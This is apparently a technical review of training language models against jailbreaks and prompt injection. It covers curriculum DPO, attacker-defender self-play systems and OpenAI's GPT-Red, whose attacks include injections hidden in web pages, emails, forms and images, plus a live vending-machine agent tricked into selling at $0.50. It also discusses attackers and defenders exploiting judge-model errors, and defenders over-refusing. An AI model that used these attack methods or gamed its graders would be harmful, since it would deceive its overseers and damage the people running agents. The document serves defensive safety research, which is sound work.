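A fixed order helped only a little, and hardly at all against this attack on Qwen3-8B (60.0% to 59.3%). The widening pool helped more, and combining the two worked best.

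Over-refusal stayed at or near zero, and the highest average with Staged-Competence was 1.1%, so the models did not become safer by refusing everything. Scores on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, were slightly lower than after standard DPO, by 0.9 to 3.0 points.

GPT-4o-mini also judged the final responses. It agreed with human reviewers on 93% of a sample of 200, and 13 of its 14 mistakes were harmful responses it labeled safe, so the true rates of harmful responses are probably somewhat higher for every method.

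The gains may be smaller in practice. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment on the original models with their refusals intact, there was little left to improve, and the largest change was from 6.7% to 3.8% on one set of prompts. The benefit was smallest for LLaMA-3-8B under an attack in which another language model rewrites its prompt after each refusal. In that test, the difference from standard DPO was within the normal variation between runs. Staged-Competence trains on a fixed set of pairs, with no attacker to write harder ones as the model improves.

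### Does the order itself matter?

Doubts about curricula predate today's language models. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained over 25,000 image classifiers on a pool of examples that grew during training, with examples added easiest first, hardest first or in random order. On standard image datasets, none of these orders had a significant advantage over ordinary training, and random order did as well as the others or better. One possible reason is that networks learn examples in a fairly consistent order on their own. Putting easy examples first did help when training was much shorter or when many labels were wrong.

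The Staged-Competence experiment lacks a control in which the pool grows but pairs are added in random order. Without it, one can't tell how much of the benefit comes from starting with easy pairs and how much from drawing on a small pool first and repeating some pairs more often.

The choice of data can also matter much more than the order. Kumar and colleagues repeated their comparison on a dataset four times larger, which they believe is noisier. LLaMA-3-8B then gave harmful responses to 72.2% of prompts after standard DPO and 65.6% after Staged-Competence. With standard DPO on the smaller, cleaned dataset, the rate was about 22%. The datasets differ in more than cleanliness, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. Qwen3-8B, however, gave harmful responses less often after Staged-Competence on the larger dataset (23.2%) than after standard DPO on the cleaned one (about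 38%).

The strongest evidence against ordering tasks by difficulty in reinforcement learning comes from *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, which also tested hard-to-easy and mixed schedules. In one experiment, models were trained on arithmetic problems of one to five steps and then tested on longer ones. On problems with 11 steps or more, the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter model rose from 3% before training to 27% with random order and 28% with easy-to-hard order. A curriculum might still help a model learn faster, or matter more for larger models.

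Not every controlled study agrees. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) found that, with the same data and amount of training, order could substantially change results in mathematics. But whether easy-first or hard-first did better depended on the model, the task and the measure of difficulty. A developer would therefore have to test several schedules to find a good one, and the tests could take more compute than the schedule saves.

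Theory offers a way to reconcile some of these findings. According to *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025), a curriculum saves attempts only if its stages, added together, are no harder than going straight to the final task. For example, if a model solves a task once in 10,000 attempts, and two intermediate stages each need about 100 attempts per success, training through those stages takes far fewer attempts. If the intermediate stages are almost as hard as the final task, the curriculum saves nothing.

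This may explain why order hardly mattered in the arithmetic experiment. The model could already solve 39% to 95% of the practice problems, depending on their length, so even random selection produced many mixed groups from the start. A curriculum helps more when nearly all the available tasks are too hard.

### Learning what the starting model could not do

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve such hard tasks. If a model fails every attempt at a problem, GRPO has no successful answer to reinforce, so training might only make the model more consistent at things it could already do occasionally. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If pass@1 rises but pass@256 does not, the model has become more reliable without solving more problems overall.

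*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found this pattern, and studies in which longer or more carefully controlled training extended what a model could solve. In tests of five models on three mathematics benchmarks, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, while the paper's curriculum raised it by 9.8.

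The average for ordinary reinforcement learning hides large differences between models. The training raised pass@256 by about 14 points for Qwen3-8B and lowered it by about 15 for a Llama model, so it can either extend or narrow the range of problems a model solves.

The curriculum runs in three rounds. In each round, the learner attempts every training problem up to 256 times, which identifies the problems it rarely or never solves. A teacher model writes worked solutions to 20 problems near the limit of the learner's ability, and the learner imitates them. Reinforcement learning then continues on a range of problems, including hard ones and enough solvable ones to keep producing groups with both correct and incorrect attempts.

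These results do not show that order alone can take a model beyond its starting abilities, because the learner also received solutions it had not found itself. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. A DeepSeek model built for this kind of reasoning solved none of the AIME 2024 competition problems on its first attempt, and only 16.7% in 256 attempts. Something in the test setup, such as a tight limit on answer length, may have held it back. If the length limit was the cause, part of the gain could come from learning to finish answers within it. Measuring the effect of the ordering would require giving a model the same teacher solutions and then training it on problems in random order.

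## Training an attacker and a defender together: three research systems

The prompts in the Staged-Competence experiment did not change as the model became safer. An attacker that learns alongside the defender can keep writing harder prompts, much as AlphaStar's exploiters kept searching for new strategies. But the defender learns almost nothing from attacks that always fail or always succeed, so the developer has to decide how the attacks should get harder as the defender improves.

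Three research systems train an attacker and a defender in different ways. Self-RedTeam, first released in June 2025, has one model play both roles, so attack and defence develop together. AdvGame (December 2025) trains two separate models at the same time and gives them goals that are not exact opposites. AdvGRPO, which Microsoft researchers published in June 2026, trains the attacker alone first and adds the defender later. All three systems train small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

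### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game with short rounds. Each round starts with a seed, a plain request that is either harmful or harmless. The model first gets attacker instructions and rewrites the seed. The rewrite must make a harmful seed harder to recognise or a harmless seed look suspicious, without changing whether the request is harmful. The same model then gets defender instructions and answers the rewritten prompt without seeing the seed. A separate judge model, WildGuard, decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.

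Before each move, the model writes private reasoning. The opponent and the judge see only the final text, so the attacker can plan how to disguise a prompt and the defender can work out a prompt's real purpose without revealing this reasoning.

The main reward has two parts. The defender gains if its response is harmless and loses if it is harmful. It also gains for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses for doing the opposite. The attacker gets exactly the negative of the defender's total, which makes this a zero-sum game. If each part is worth one point, the totals are:

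| Rewritten prompt | Response | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

If every prompt were harmful, the defender could get the top score by refusing everything. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, refusing everything averages one point per round, while refusing only the harmful ones averages two.

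Both roles also earn a small reward for keeping their reasoning separate from their answer, and the attacker earns one for keeping the prompt in the same category as its seed. Half of the seeds go straight to the defender, so that it also practises on plain requests.

After each batch of rounds, the model learns from both roles at once. The algorithm is similar to GRPO but plays each prompt only once. It compares each score only with others from the same role, attacker or defender. Liu and colleagues found this separation critical, because the same parameters are learning from opposite rewards.

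Self-play alone made the models worse at ordinary conversation. Qwen2.5-14B's win rate against GPT-4o on a chat benchmark fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Liu and colleagues therefore added supervised training on the original model's answers to harmless requests, which brought the win rate to 38.1%. The extra training also weakened the defence. On WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreaks based on tactics real users have tried, the attack success rate was 27.2% without it and 37.2% with it.

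The value of private reasoning depended on the model. With it, Llama-3.1-8B answered 85.2% of harmless prompts that look like attacks, but only 52.8% without it. Qwen2.5-14B answered about 95% either way, and without private reasoning it didn't need the extra supervised training to keep its conversational quality.

### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Liu and colleagues also prove a theorem about an idealised version of the game. The attacker chooses a prompt, the defender responds, and the judge gives the pair a score r between −1 and 1. An unsafe response scores −1, a refusal scores 0, and a safe response can score more than 0 if it is also helpful. The attacker tries to minimise the average score and the defender tries to maximise it:

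min (over attackers) max (over defenders) of the average r(prompt, response)

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. The theorem states that at a Nash equilibrium, r is at least 0 for every possible prompt, so the judge would classify every response as safe.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that, at equilibrium, the defender gives an unsafe response to some prompt. An attacker that sends only that prompt would reduce the defender's score to −1, the lowest possible. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's equilibrium score must also be −1. But the defender could score 0 by refusing everything, so this is not an equilibrium.

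The proof assumes that refusing always scores at least 0 and that the attacker can send any prompt. "Safe" means only that the judge considers the response safe. The proof also treats the defender's response to each prompt as fixed, but language models normally sample their responses. With sampling, the same argument shows only that the average score on each prompt is not negative. If a helpful answer scores 1 and a harmful one scores −1, a defender that answers a prompt helpfully nine times out of ten and harmfully once still averages 0.8.

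The theorem doesn't directly apply to the real training, which adds rewards for format and for staying close to the seed. Liu and colleagues treat these as rules about which strategies each player may use, and argue that the theorem then covers every attacker that follows the rules. But under one of these rules, the defender must not refuse harmless prompts, which excludes the refuse-everything defender that the proof relies on. Repairing the proof would require assuming that some permitted defender can refuse every harmful prompt and answer every harmless one safely.

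The theorem also does not show that training will reach an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Self-RedTeam trains for only about 200 updates, each based on a small sample of rounds. Each update makes the model more likely to repeat what worked against its current opponent, but the opponent then changes too. The two roles can therefore cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. Self-RedTeam does not keep earlier attackers as opponents, so the defender could forget how to handle an old attack without losing any reward. Even if the scores level off, the attacker may have failed to find the remaining weaknesses. On WildJailbreak, attacks still succeeded against the trained model 37.2% of the time, so it was far from safe against every prompt.

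### Two models with different goals

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that the attacker and the defender should be separate models, because training one model in both roles pulls the same parameters in opposite directions. A model that learns to refuse harmful requests may also refuse to write attacks, and a model that can write attacks is unsafe as a defender because the right prompt could get it to write them for a user. The standard Llama-3.1-8B refused to write attacks, so they used a version without its built-in refusals as the attacker.

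They also object to the zero-sum reward. AdvGame's defender should answer harmless requests and deflect harmful ones, which means offering safe information on a related subject. If the attacker won whenever the defender failed at this, it could win by getting the defender to write gibberish, which neither answers nor deflects. Learning to resist such attacks would do little to prevent misuse. AdvGame therefore gives the attacker a goal of its own:

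| Seed | Defender's goal | Attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Deflect | Get the defender to comply |
| Harmless | Comply | Get the defender to deflect |

In the refund example, the attacker would succeed by getting the agent to grant a forbidden refund or turn away an honest customer, but not by making it talk nonsense.

AdvGame also replaces direct scores with preferences, because language models are better at choosing between two responses than at giving each one a consistent score. The attacker writes two prompts from the same seed, and a judge model then makes up to three kinds of decision:

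1. It checks whether each prompt keeps the meaning of the seed. If only one does, that prompt wins automatically. If neither does, AdvGame ignores the seed.
2. The defender writes two responses to each faithful prompt, and the judge picks the better one.
3. If both prompts are faithful, the judge compares the defender's winning responses and picks the prompt that came closer to the attacker's goal.

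One seed can therefore produce two preference pairs for the defender and one for the attacker. Both models train on their pairs with DPO. They generate new pairs throughout training, unlike the models in the Staged-Competence experiment.

Two details of AdvGame affect how quickly the opponent gets harder. It compares the attacker's prompts using the defender's better responses, so the attacker practises against a slightly stronger defender than the current one. It also generates prompts and responses with a running average of each model's recent parameters instead of the latest ones, so each player's behaviour changes more gradually. Without this averaging, the attack success rate against AdvGame's Qwen2.5-7B on WildJailbreak was 49.5% instead of 8.5%.

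### Training the attacker first

Microsoft's AdvGRPO slows the defender down instead. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, found that when neither model has had any special training, the defender soon dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones. Nearly all its attempts then earn the same high score, and GRPO has little to learn from. They therefore train in stages:

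- **Single-turn attacks.** The attacker writes one prompt at a time against a frozen copy of GPT-4.1. Early on, it has to overcome its own tendency to refuse the task.
- **Multi-turn attacks.** The attacker continues from the single-turn stage but can now hold a conversation of up to three turns. It sees each reply before writing the next message, and each turn gets its own score. The conversation ends early if an attack clearly succeeds.
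- **Co-training.** A trained attacker faces an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B. The two take turns learning, with ten updates for one while the other stays frozen. Half of the defender's tasks are harmless requests.

The first two stages produced strong attackers. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, training raised the success rate of a 14-billion-parameter attacker against GPT-4.1 from 33.0% to 79.5% in one turn, and from 60.0% to 91.0% in up to five turns. Models whose refusals had been removed but that had no attack training reached at most 55.0%, so removing refusals was not enough to produce a strong attacker. The defenders that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested had trained only against single-turn attacks, so the results don't show whether the multi-turn stage would help a defender.

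GPT-4.1 also serves as the judge and scores several qualities in separate channels. For the attack channel, it rates from 0 to 10 how well the response matches the harmful request, how harmful it is and how detailed it is:

attack score = match × (harm + detail) / 200

Multiplying by the match gives an off-topic response a score of zero. A second channel rates how faithful and coherent the attacker's prompt is and how well it follows the assigned strategy. A third rates the private reasoning of attackers that use it, and gives a low score when that reasoning leads the attacker to abandon the task. The defender's reward is 1 minus the attack score on harmful requests, and a separate helpfulness score on harmless ones.

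If training simply added the attacker's channels together, one could drown out another. Suppose four attempts at the same request get these scores, with a weight of 1 for the attack and 0.5 for the prompt, as in AdvGRPO:

| Attempt | Attack score | Prompt score | Simple total | Total after separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1.08 |
| B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.08 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.08 |
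| D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | +1.23 |

Only attempt D made progress against the defender, but the simple total gives a higher score to B and C, which were well written but failed. AdvGRPO turns each channel into an advantage with GRPO's formula before adding them, which puts D clearly ahead.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested three parts of the method by removing them one at a time. They ran each version three times, for 300 updates per run. The numbers are attack success rates, with standard deviations for WildJailbreak. DAN is a set of jailbreaks that tell the model to take on an unrestricted persona.

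| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9% | 21.8% ± 5.4 | 22.9% |
| Simple total of the channels | 5.9% | 30.4% ± 14.9 | 27.3% |
| Switching roles after every update | 6.0% | 22.9% ± 6.6 | 28.2% |
| Attacker without earlier training | 7.1% | 32.1% ± 16.9 | 29.4% |

Helpfulness and general knowledge hardly changed in any version. Starting with a trained attacker seems to help, since the version that started with an untrained one did worse on every safety test. But with three runs per version, the 10-point difference on WildJailbreak is about as large as its standard error. Even the version with an untrained attacker was far safer than the original model, which had an attack success rate of 85.9%.

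### How much safer the defenders became

Each paper reports results for a Qwen2.5-7B defender. WildGuardTest is another set of disguised harmful prompts. XSTest has harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a process on a computer. WildJailbreak also includes harmless prompts that imitate jailbreaks. The table gives percentages before and after training, as each team measured them for its own system:

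| Test | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | AdvGRPO (7B attacker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, attack success | 27.8 → 16.1 | 31.6 → 4.7 | 18.8 → 8.1 |
| WildJailbreak, attack success | 86.4 → 48.9 | 69.6 → 8.5 | 85.9 → 31.7 |
| DAN, attack success | 39.0 → 22.2 | 36.3 → 10.3 | 39.3 → 25.7 |
| WildGuardTest, attack success | 30.3 → 17.9 | 38.6 → 1.2 | 23.7 → 2.0 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless prompts answered | 99.2 → 97.9 | 100.0 → 94.4 | 99.2 → 95.6 |
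| XSTest, harmless prompts answered | 94.8 → 96.0 | 82.4 → 81.2 | 95.6 → 95.6 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 71.7 → 71.9 | 71.8 → 71.8 | 73.5 → 73.4 |

The columns can't be used to rank the systems, because the teams scored responses differently. The teams started from the same model, yet its reported attack success rate on WildJailbreak ranges from 69.6% to 86.4%. Bullwinkel and colleagues nevertheless compare their results with numbers they copied from the AdvGame paper for the other two systems. On XSTest, they report that their defender answered more harmless questions (95.6%) than Self-RedTeam (82.8%) or AdvGame (81.2%). But the starting model scored 95.6% in their test and only 82.4% in the AdvGame paper, so nearly all of the difference existed before training.

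Paulus and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam and AdvGame with the same judge. On Qwen2.5-7B, attacks succeeded much less often against AdvGame's model than against Self-RedTeam's on all four safety tests, with rates of 8.5% and 41.1% on WildJailbreak, for example. But AdvGame had more resources: it could train for up to 48 hours on 16 graphics processors, while Self-RedTeam took two to four hours on four of the same type. AdvGame also used a larger judge model during training. Because the comparison is between whole training setups, it doesn't isolate the benefit of separate models or different goals.

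Over-refusal was mostly mild in Qwen models but could be severe in others. After AdvGame training, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 69.9% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, down from 98.8%. Paulus and colleagues think the attacker it trained against was too weak to write convincing harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, so the defender had little practice in recognising them. A stronger attacker doesn't always reduce over-refusal, however. When Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced their 7-billion-parameter attacker with the 14-billion-parameter one, attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 31.7% to 21.2%, but the share of harmless prompts answered also fell, from 95.6% to 88.8%. Each of these figures comes from a single training run.

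General knowledge barely changed in most cases, but some other abilities declined. Self-RedTeam lowered all four standard models' scores by about 6 to 9 points on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as length limits. On a similar test, AdvGame raised Qwen's score by 1.3 points and lowered Llama's by 1.8, and AdvGRPO lowered Qwen's by 1.6.

All of these systems train the defender against an adapting attacker, but the adaptation accounts for only part of the improvement. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also trained defenders on a fixed set of prompts, with the same extra supervised training. For Qwen2.5-7B, using an adapting attacker instead lowered attack success on WildJailbreak from 56.6% to 48.9%, but made almost no difference on HarmBench (15.9% and 16.1%) or DAN (21.4% and 22.2%). Qwen2.5-14B benefited more, by 13 points on WildJailbreak and two on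 HarmBench. Similarly, when AdvGame's attacker learned only the correct output format, attack success rose from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak, but only from 4.7% to 5.1% on HarmBench. Both systems took their seeds from WildJailbreak, so the adapting attacker helped most on prompts related to the training data.

The defenders also remained vulnerable to kinds of attack they had not practised against. Self-RedTeam reduced the success rate of an attack spread over several turns only from 88% to 80% on Qwen2.5-7B. AdvGame reduced the success rate from 45.0% to 7.2% for one method that rewrites readable prompts, but a method that produces unreadable strings of characters still succeeded 25.3% of the time.

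### Attackers that repeat themselves

An attacker can keep succeeding without varying its attacks, and the defender then learns to resist only one tactic. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic by the end, even though the seeds covered many subjects. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks, presumably because a tactic stopped working once the defender learned to resist it.

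Bullwinkel and colleagues saw a similar loss of variety, as their attackers came to rely on a narrow set of fictional framings. They attribute this to the reward, since GRPO reinforces whatever works reliably and does not reward the attacker for trying alternatives. They suspect that this narrow range of attacks is why their defenders did relatively poorly on DAN, whose prompts work differently. They also stop co-training when the attack score levels off, because further training could overfit the defender to a few familiar attacks.

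They then tried two ways to preserve variety while training attackers against a fixed GPT-4.1. The first gave the attacker a bonus for less predictable wording. This raised a measure of variety in meaning from 0.30 to 0.34 but lowered attack success from 83.9% to 73.4%, and a larger bonus produced incoherent text. The second adjusted each word's effect on training to keep the wording from becoming more predictable, but variety and success barely changed. With both methods, most attacks still disguised the request in much the same way.

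These tests used a fixed defender, so they provide little evidence about whether co-training would have restored some variety, as it did in Self-RedTeam. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding attacks that differ in strategy from earlier ones, giving the attacker more varied instructions, or training it against many defenders, as GPT-Red does. AlphaStar's league also reset its attackers and kept old copies of them as opponents, but none of these three systems does either.

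### When the judge is wrong

In all three systems, a judge model decides whether an attack succeeded, and both the attacker and the defender can learn to exploit its mistakes. The defender can score well while giving harmful answers if the judge misses harmful content in unusual wording, and the attacker can score well by asking for harmless answers that the judge mistakes for harmful ones.

Wrongly flagging safe responses as harmful matters more as the defender improves. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. When half of the responses are harmful, only about 2% of the attacker's apparent successes are false. When 1% are harmful, about 69% are false, so the attacker is learning mostly from the judge's errors.

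Liu and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence that Self-RedTeam's gains are real. First, when they trained with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and tested with WildGuard, the defender did even better on eight of 11 measures. Second, attacks that adapt to the defender succeeded less often after training, according to other judge models. Third, the model improved on benchmarks with their own labels. This third piece of evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the labels seem to describe the prompts, and a classifier still has to decide whether each response is a refusal.

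The AdvGame paper checks these results more independently. Paulus and colleagues used GPT-4o to score the Qwen2.5-7B model that Liu and colleagues had released. On HarmBench, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, training had reduced attack success by 41% to 47% in relative terms, close to the original results. On DAN, Liu and colleagues had reported a fall from 39.0% to 22.2%, but Paulus and colleagues measured 36.3% both before and after training. Paulus and colleagues also changed the question they asked the judge, so it is unclear which score is wrong, but a gain that depends on the scoring method is not good evidence of safety.

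As a safeguard, AdvGame has the judge choose the better of two responses. When Paulus and colleagues had it score each response separately instead, attack success on HarmBench rose from 4.7% to 14.1%, and a measure of answer quality fell. They take this as a sign that separate scores are easier to exploit, though they don't claim that this holds in general. Comparisons also have weaknesses, since one response has to win even when both are harmful, and the judge could make the same mistake every time.

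AdvGRPO adds fixed rules that override the judge, though they work only against tricks that someone has already noticed. For example, the defender gets a score of zero if its answer to an English request contains too many non-Latin letters (the threshold is 30%), because such an answer might fool the judge. The attacker gets zero on the prompt channel if the layout of its text suggests that it has answered the harmful request itself instead of writing an attack.

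Even with these rules, the attacker still scores 0.5 when the judge gives a response full marks for match and detail but none for harm. This flaw could teach the defender to avoid detailed, safe answers on sensitive subjects. GPT-4.1 also judged its own responses during the attacker-only stages, although Bullwinkel and colleagues used a separate classifier to measure the final attack success rates.

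All of these checks compare one automatic judge with another, so they can miss errors that the judges share.

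## GPT-Red: an attacker trained at the scale of a production model

The systems built by Liu, Paulus, Bullwinkel and their colleagues were small. In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, a much larger system that specialises in prompt injection attacks. OpenAI trained it with about as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on its released GPT-5 models. It then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, a family of three models: Sol, the flagship, and the cheaper Terra and Luna.

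GPT-Red and GPT-5.6 were trained in separate processes. GPT-Red learned through self-play to attack a population of other models while they learned to resist it. After GPT-Red had finished training, OpenAI mixed its attacks into the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6, so GPT-Red did not learn from GPT-5.6. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that nobody outside the company can use it for real attacks.

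### Which instructions an agent should follow

An agent reads text from sources that deserve different levels of trust. OpenAI's models rank these sources in an instruction hierarchy: the system message first, then the application developer's message, the user's message, and finally the output of tools, such as web pages, emails and files. In a direct prompt injection, the user tries to override the system or developer message. In an indirect one, a third party hides instructions in a tool's output.

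Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Let B be the set of acceptable responses, which at first contains every possible response, and let C be the responses that the next source's instructions allow. Going from the most trusted source to the least:

new B = B ∩ C, if at least one response is in both sets; otherwise B stays the same

In the refund example, the developer's message limits B to responses that follow the shop's policy. A customer's request for a reply in French narrows B further. An instruction in the returns form to refund every order has no overlap with B, so the agent ignores it. Taken literally, the rule would still allow any instruction in a web page that nobody had thought to forbid. For indirect attacks, OpenAI therefore rewards the model for ignoring the injected instruction and doing what the user asked.

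IH-Challenge is also a training dataset. Its tasks have simple rules, such as never revealing a PIN, and an attacker tries to make the model break them by writing a less trusted message. A short program checks each response, so there is no judge model to fool. Some tasks discourage over-refusal by including harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the instructions describe as not confidential.

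The attacker in IH-Challenge is a frozen model without safety training. It can test a limited number of drafts on the current defender before it submits one. The attacks still get harder during training because they have to work against a defender that keeps improving. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way and raised its average robustness on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its robustness against human red-teamers who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%.

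### One round of self-play

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and the training used a wider range of tasks than IH-Challenge. If the defender were the shop's refund agent, a round would go like this:

1. The training system picks a task, such as a customer's refund request, and a defender from the population.
2. It picks a place for the attack and a goal. The place might be the "reason for return" box and the goal an unauthorised refund. GPT-Red usually sees the customer's latest message and the original contents of the box.
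3. GPT-Red writes a draft, tries it on the defender and revises it. After each try it may see what the defender did, feedback from judge models and often the probabilities behind the defender's words.
4. GPT-Red submits a final attack. Programs and other models check that it keeps to the rules, and an invalid attack earns zero.
5. The system puts the attack in its place, and the defender continues the task from there.
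6. The system checks whether the attack reached its goal and whether the defender completed the customer's request.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models. The practice attempts from step 3 don't count.

The limits in steps 2 and 4 keep the game realistic. GPT-Red can change one tool response or a few unprivileged files, but not the tool itself or the user's instruction files. Without these limits, it could win by changing things no real attacker could reach, and the defender would learn nothing useful.

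The drafts matter because an attacker can learn from a failure. In a test on IH-Challenge tasks, OpenAI gave a frozen attacker a fixed number of calls to the defender. The attacker succeeded more often when it used those calls to revise its attacks in sequence than when it used them for independent attempts, and the gap grew with the number of calls.

### Adding an attacker to ordinary tasks

According to the *GPT-Red* paper, OpenAI made most of these tasks by taking ones it already used to train its models' general abilities and giving the attacker control of one part. For example, the defender might be researching a question on the web, and one of the pages contains an attack. In other tasks, the attack is in an email, a calendar entry, the output of a developer's function or a file in a software project. In some, GPT-Red has to put its text inside an image, such as an advertisement on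 a page that the defender sees as a screenshot.

This approach makes it easy to produce a lot of varied training material, and the supply grows whenever OpenAI adds ordinary tasks. It also means that each task already has a definition of success, which the defender's reward needs. In simplified form, a round of indirect injection can end in three ways:

| Injected instruction | Original task | GPT-Red | Defender |
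|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | Finished or not | Succeeds | Fails |
| Ignored | Finished | Fails | Succeeds |
| Ignored | Not finished | Fails | Fails |

The last row guards against over-refusal. A refund agent would fail if it dropped every case with an odd note in the form. It has to read the form, find the real reason for the return and ignore the rest.

Both sides can fail at once, as the last row shows, so the game is not zero-sum, unlike Self-RedTeam's. GPT-Red gains nothing by merely confusing the defender, the behaviour that Paulus and colleagues wanted to avoid. For the same reason, when GPT-Red replaces an image, the new one must still contain the facts the defender needs for its task.

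The training also includes jailbreaks, in which GPT-Red tries to steer a conversation toward a harmful answer. A judge scores how close the defender's response comes to the most harmful answer possible. Because no program can check how harmful a response is, OpenAI added filters against cheating. For example, GPT-Red gets no credit for an attack that already contains the harmful content and only asks the defender to translate it.

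### One opponent or many

OpenAI tested whether the attacker needs to learn. In a smaller experiment on IH-Challenge tasks, it trained defenders against three kinds of attacker. Two were frozen models, one that wrote attacks without trying them out and one that could test and revise its drafts. The third learned through self-play. On direct injections not seen in training, the defenders that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

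During self-play, the attacker's success rate fell each time the defender learned to resist a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. Simple attacks appeared before complicated ones, so the two models produced a kind of unplanned curriculum. Later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender, which suggests that the attacker was not just cycling through the same strategies. An attacker trained against a fixed defender did well against that defender but worse against others.

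In preliminary runs of self-play with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies, a problem Bullwinkel and colleagues also saw in their attackers. OpenAI found that training against many defenders, especially ones robust to different kinds of attack, pushed the attacker to look for each one's particular weakness. AlphaStar's league used a varied population for a similar reason.

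To show that GPT-Red tailors its attacks to a particular defender, OpenAI trained an early version against nine frozen defenders. It then tried the attacks that had worked on one defender against the other eight, where they often failed or worked less well. This is good evidence of tailoring if attacks transfer poorly in both directions between two defenders. If they transfer poorly in only one direction, one defender may just be weaker. The test also gives little evidence of how the defenders would have improved, since none of them was learning.

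For the full run, OpenAI used a population that included its most robust earlier models, up to GPT-5.5. It also mixed in ordinary training tasks to keep GPT-Red honest and good at following instructions. An attacker that ignores instructions would be hard to use because it has to respect the limits of each exercise.

### GPT-Red against people

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers using scenarios from a public competition held in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition, which the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. The competition had 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and keep the agent's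 final reply from revealing it.

The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes came at a roughly constant rate throughout, so participants didn't seem to be running out of ideas. The rules favored attackers, who could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, and most of the models had extended reasoning switched off. For both reasons, the percentages don't estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

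OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios with GPT-5.1 as the target. Its announcement, also titled *GPT-Red*, reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of them, compared with 13% for people. Part of the difference comes from testing drafts against the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without access to the target, and much better when it could test its drafts. GPT-Red did better still with the same number of tests. OpenAI adds that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

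GPT-Red also attacked a live AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation and then sent its attack to the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. The refund agent would face similar attacks, and this result shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on a live system.

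### Training on weak attacks and testing on strong ones

OpenAI tried each of GPT-Red's indirect attacks several times on a defender model and ranked the attacks by their average success rate. It trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing.

With a random split, many test attacks would closely resemble training attacks of the same strength, and a model could do well by remembering them. Training on the weaker half and testing on the stronger half tests whether what the model learns from weak attacks helps it against stronger ones. But the same attacker wrote both halves, so they may share habits that a different attacker would not have. Each success rate also comes from a limited number of trials, so some attacks will have landed in the stronger half by luck.

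OpenAI also held out one dataset from each general area, such as web search, and the whole area of coding agents. These are the main results for GPT-5.6:

| Test | Attacks from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong attacks, held-out datasets and coding tasks | Automated red-teaming | Resisted from just over 50% to 89%, depending on the set |
| New attacks in the 2025 competition's scenarios | GPT-Red, testing and revising its drafts | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
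| Attacks saved from the 2025 competition | People | Resisted all of them, after correction of one grading error |
| Direct attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | An attacker trained to specialise in them | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

OpenAI ran the models at roughly their high reasoning setting. In the exercise with new attacks, it left out the protections its products add around the model, so an equally skilled attacker should do worse against the real product.

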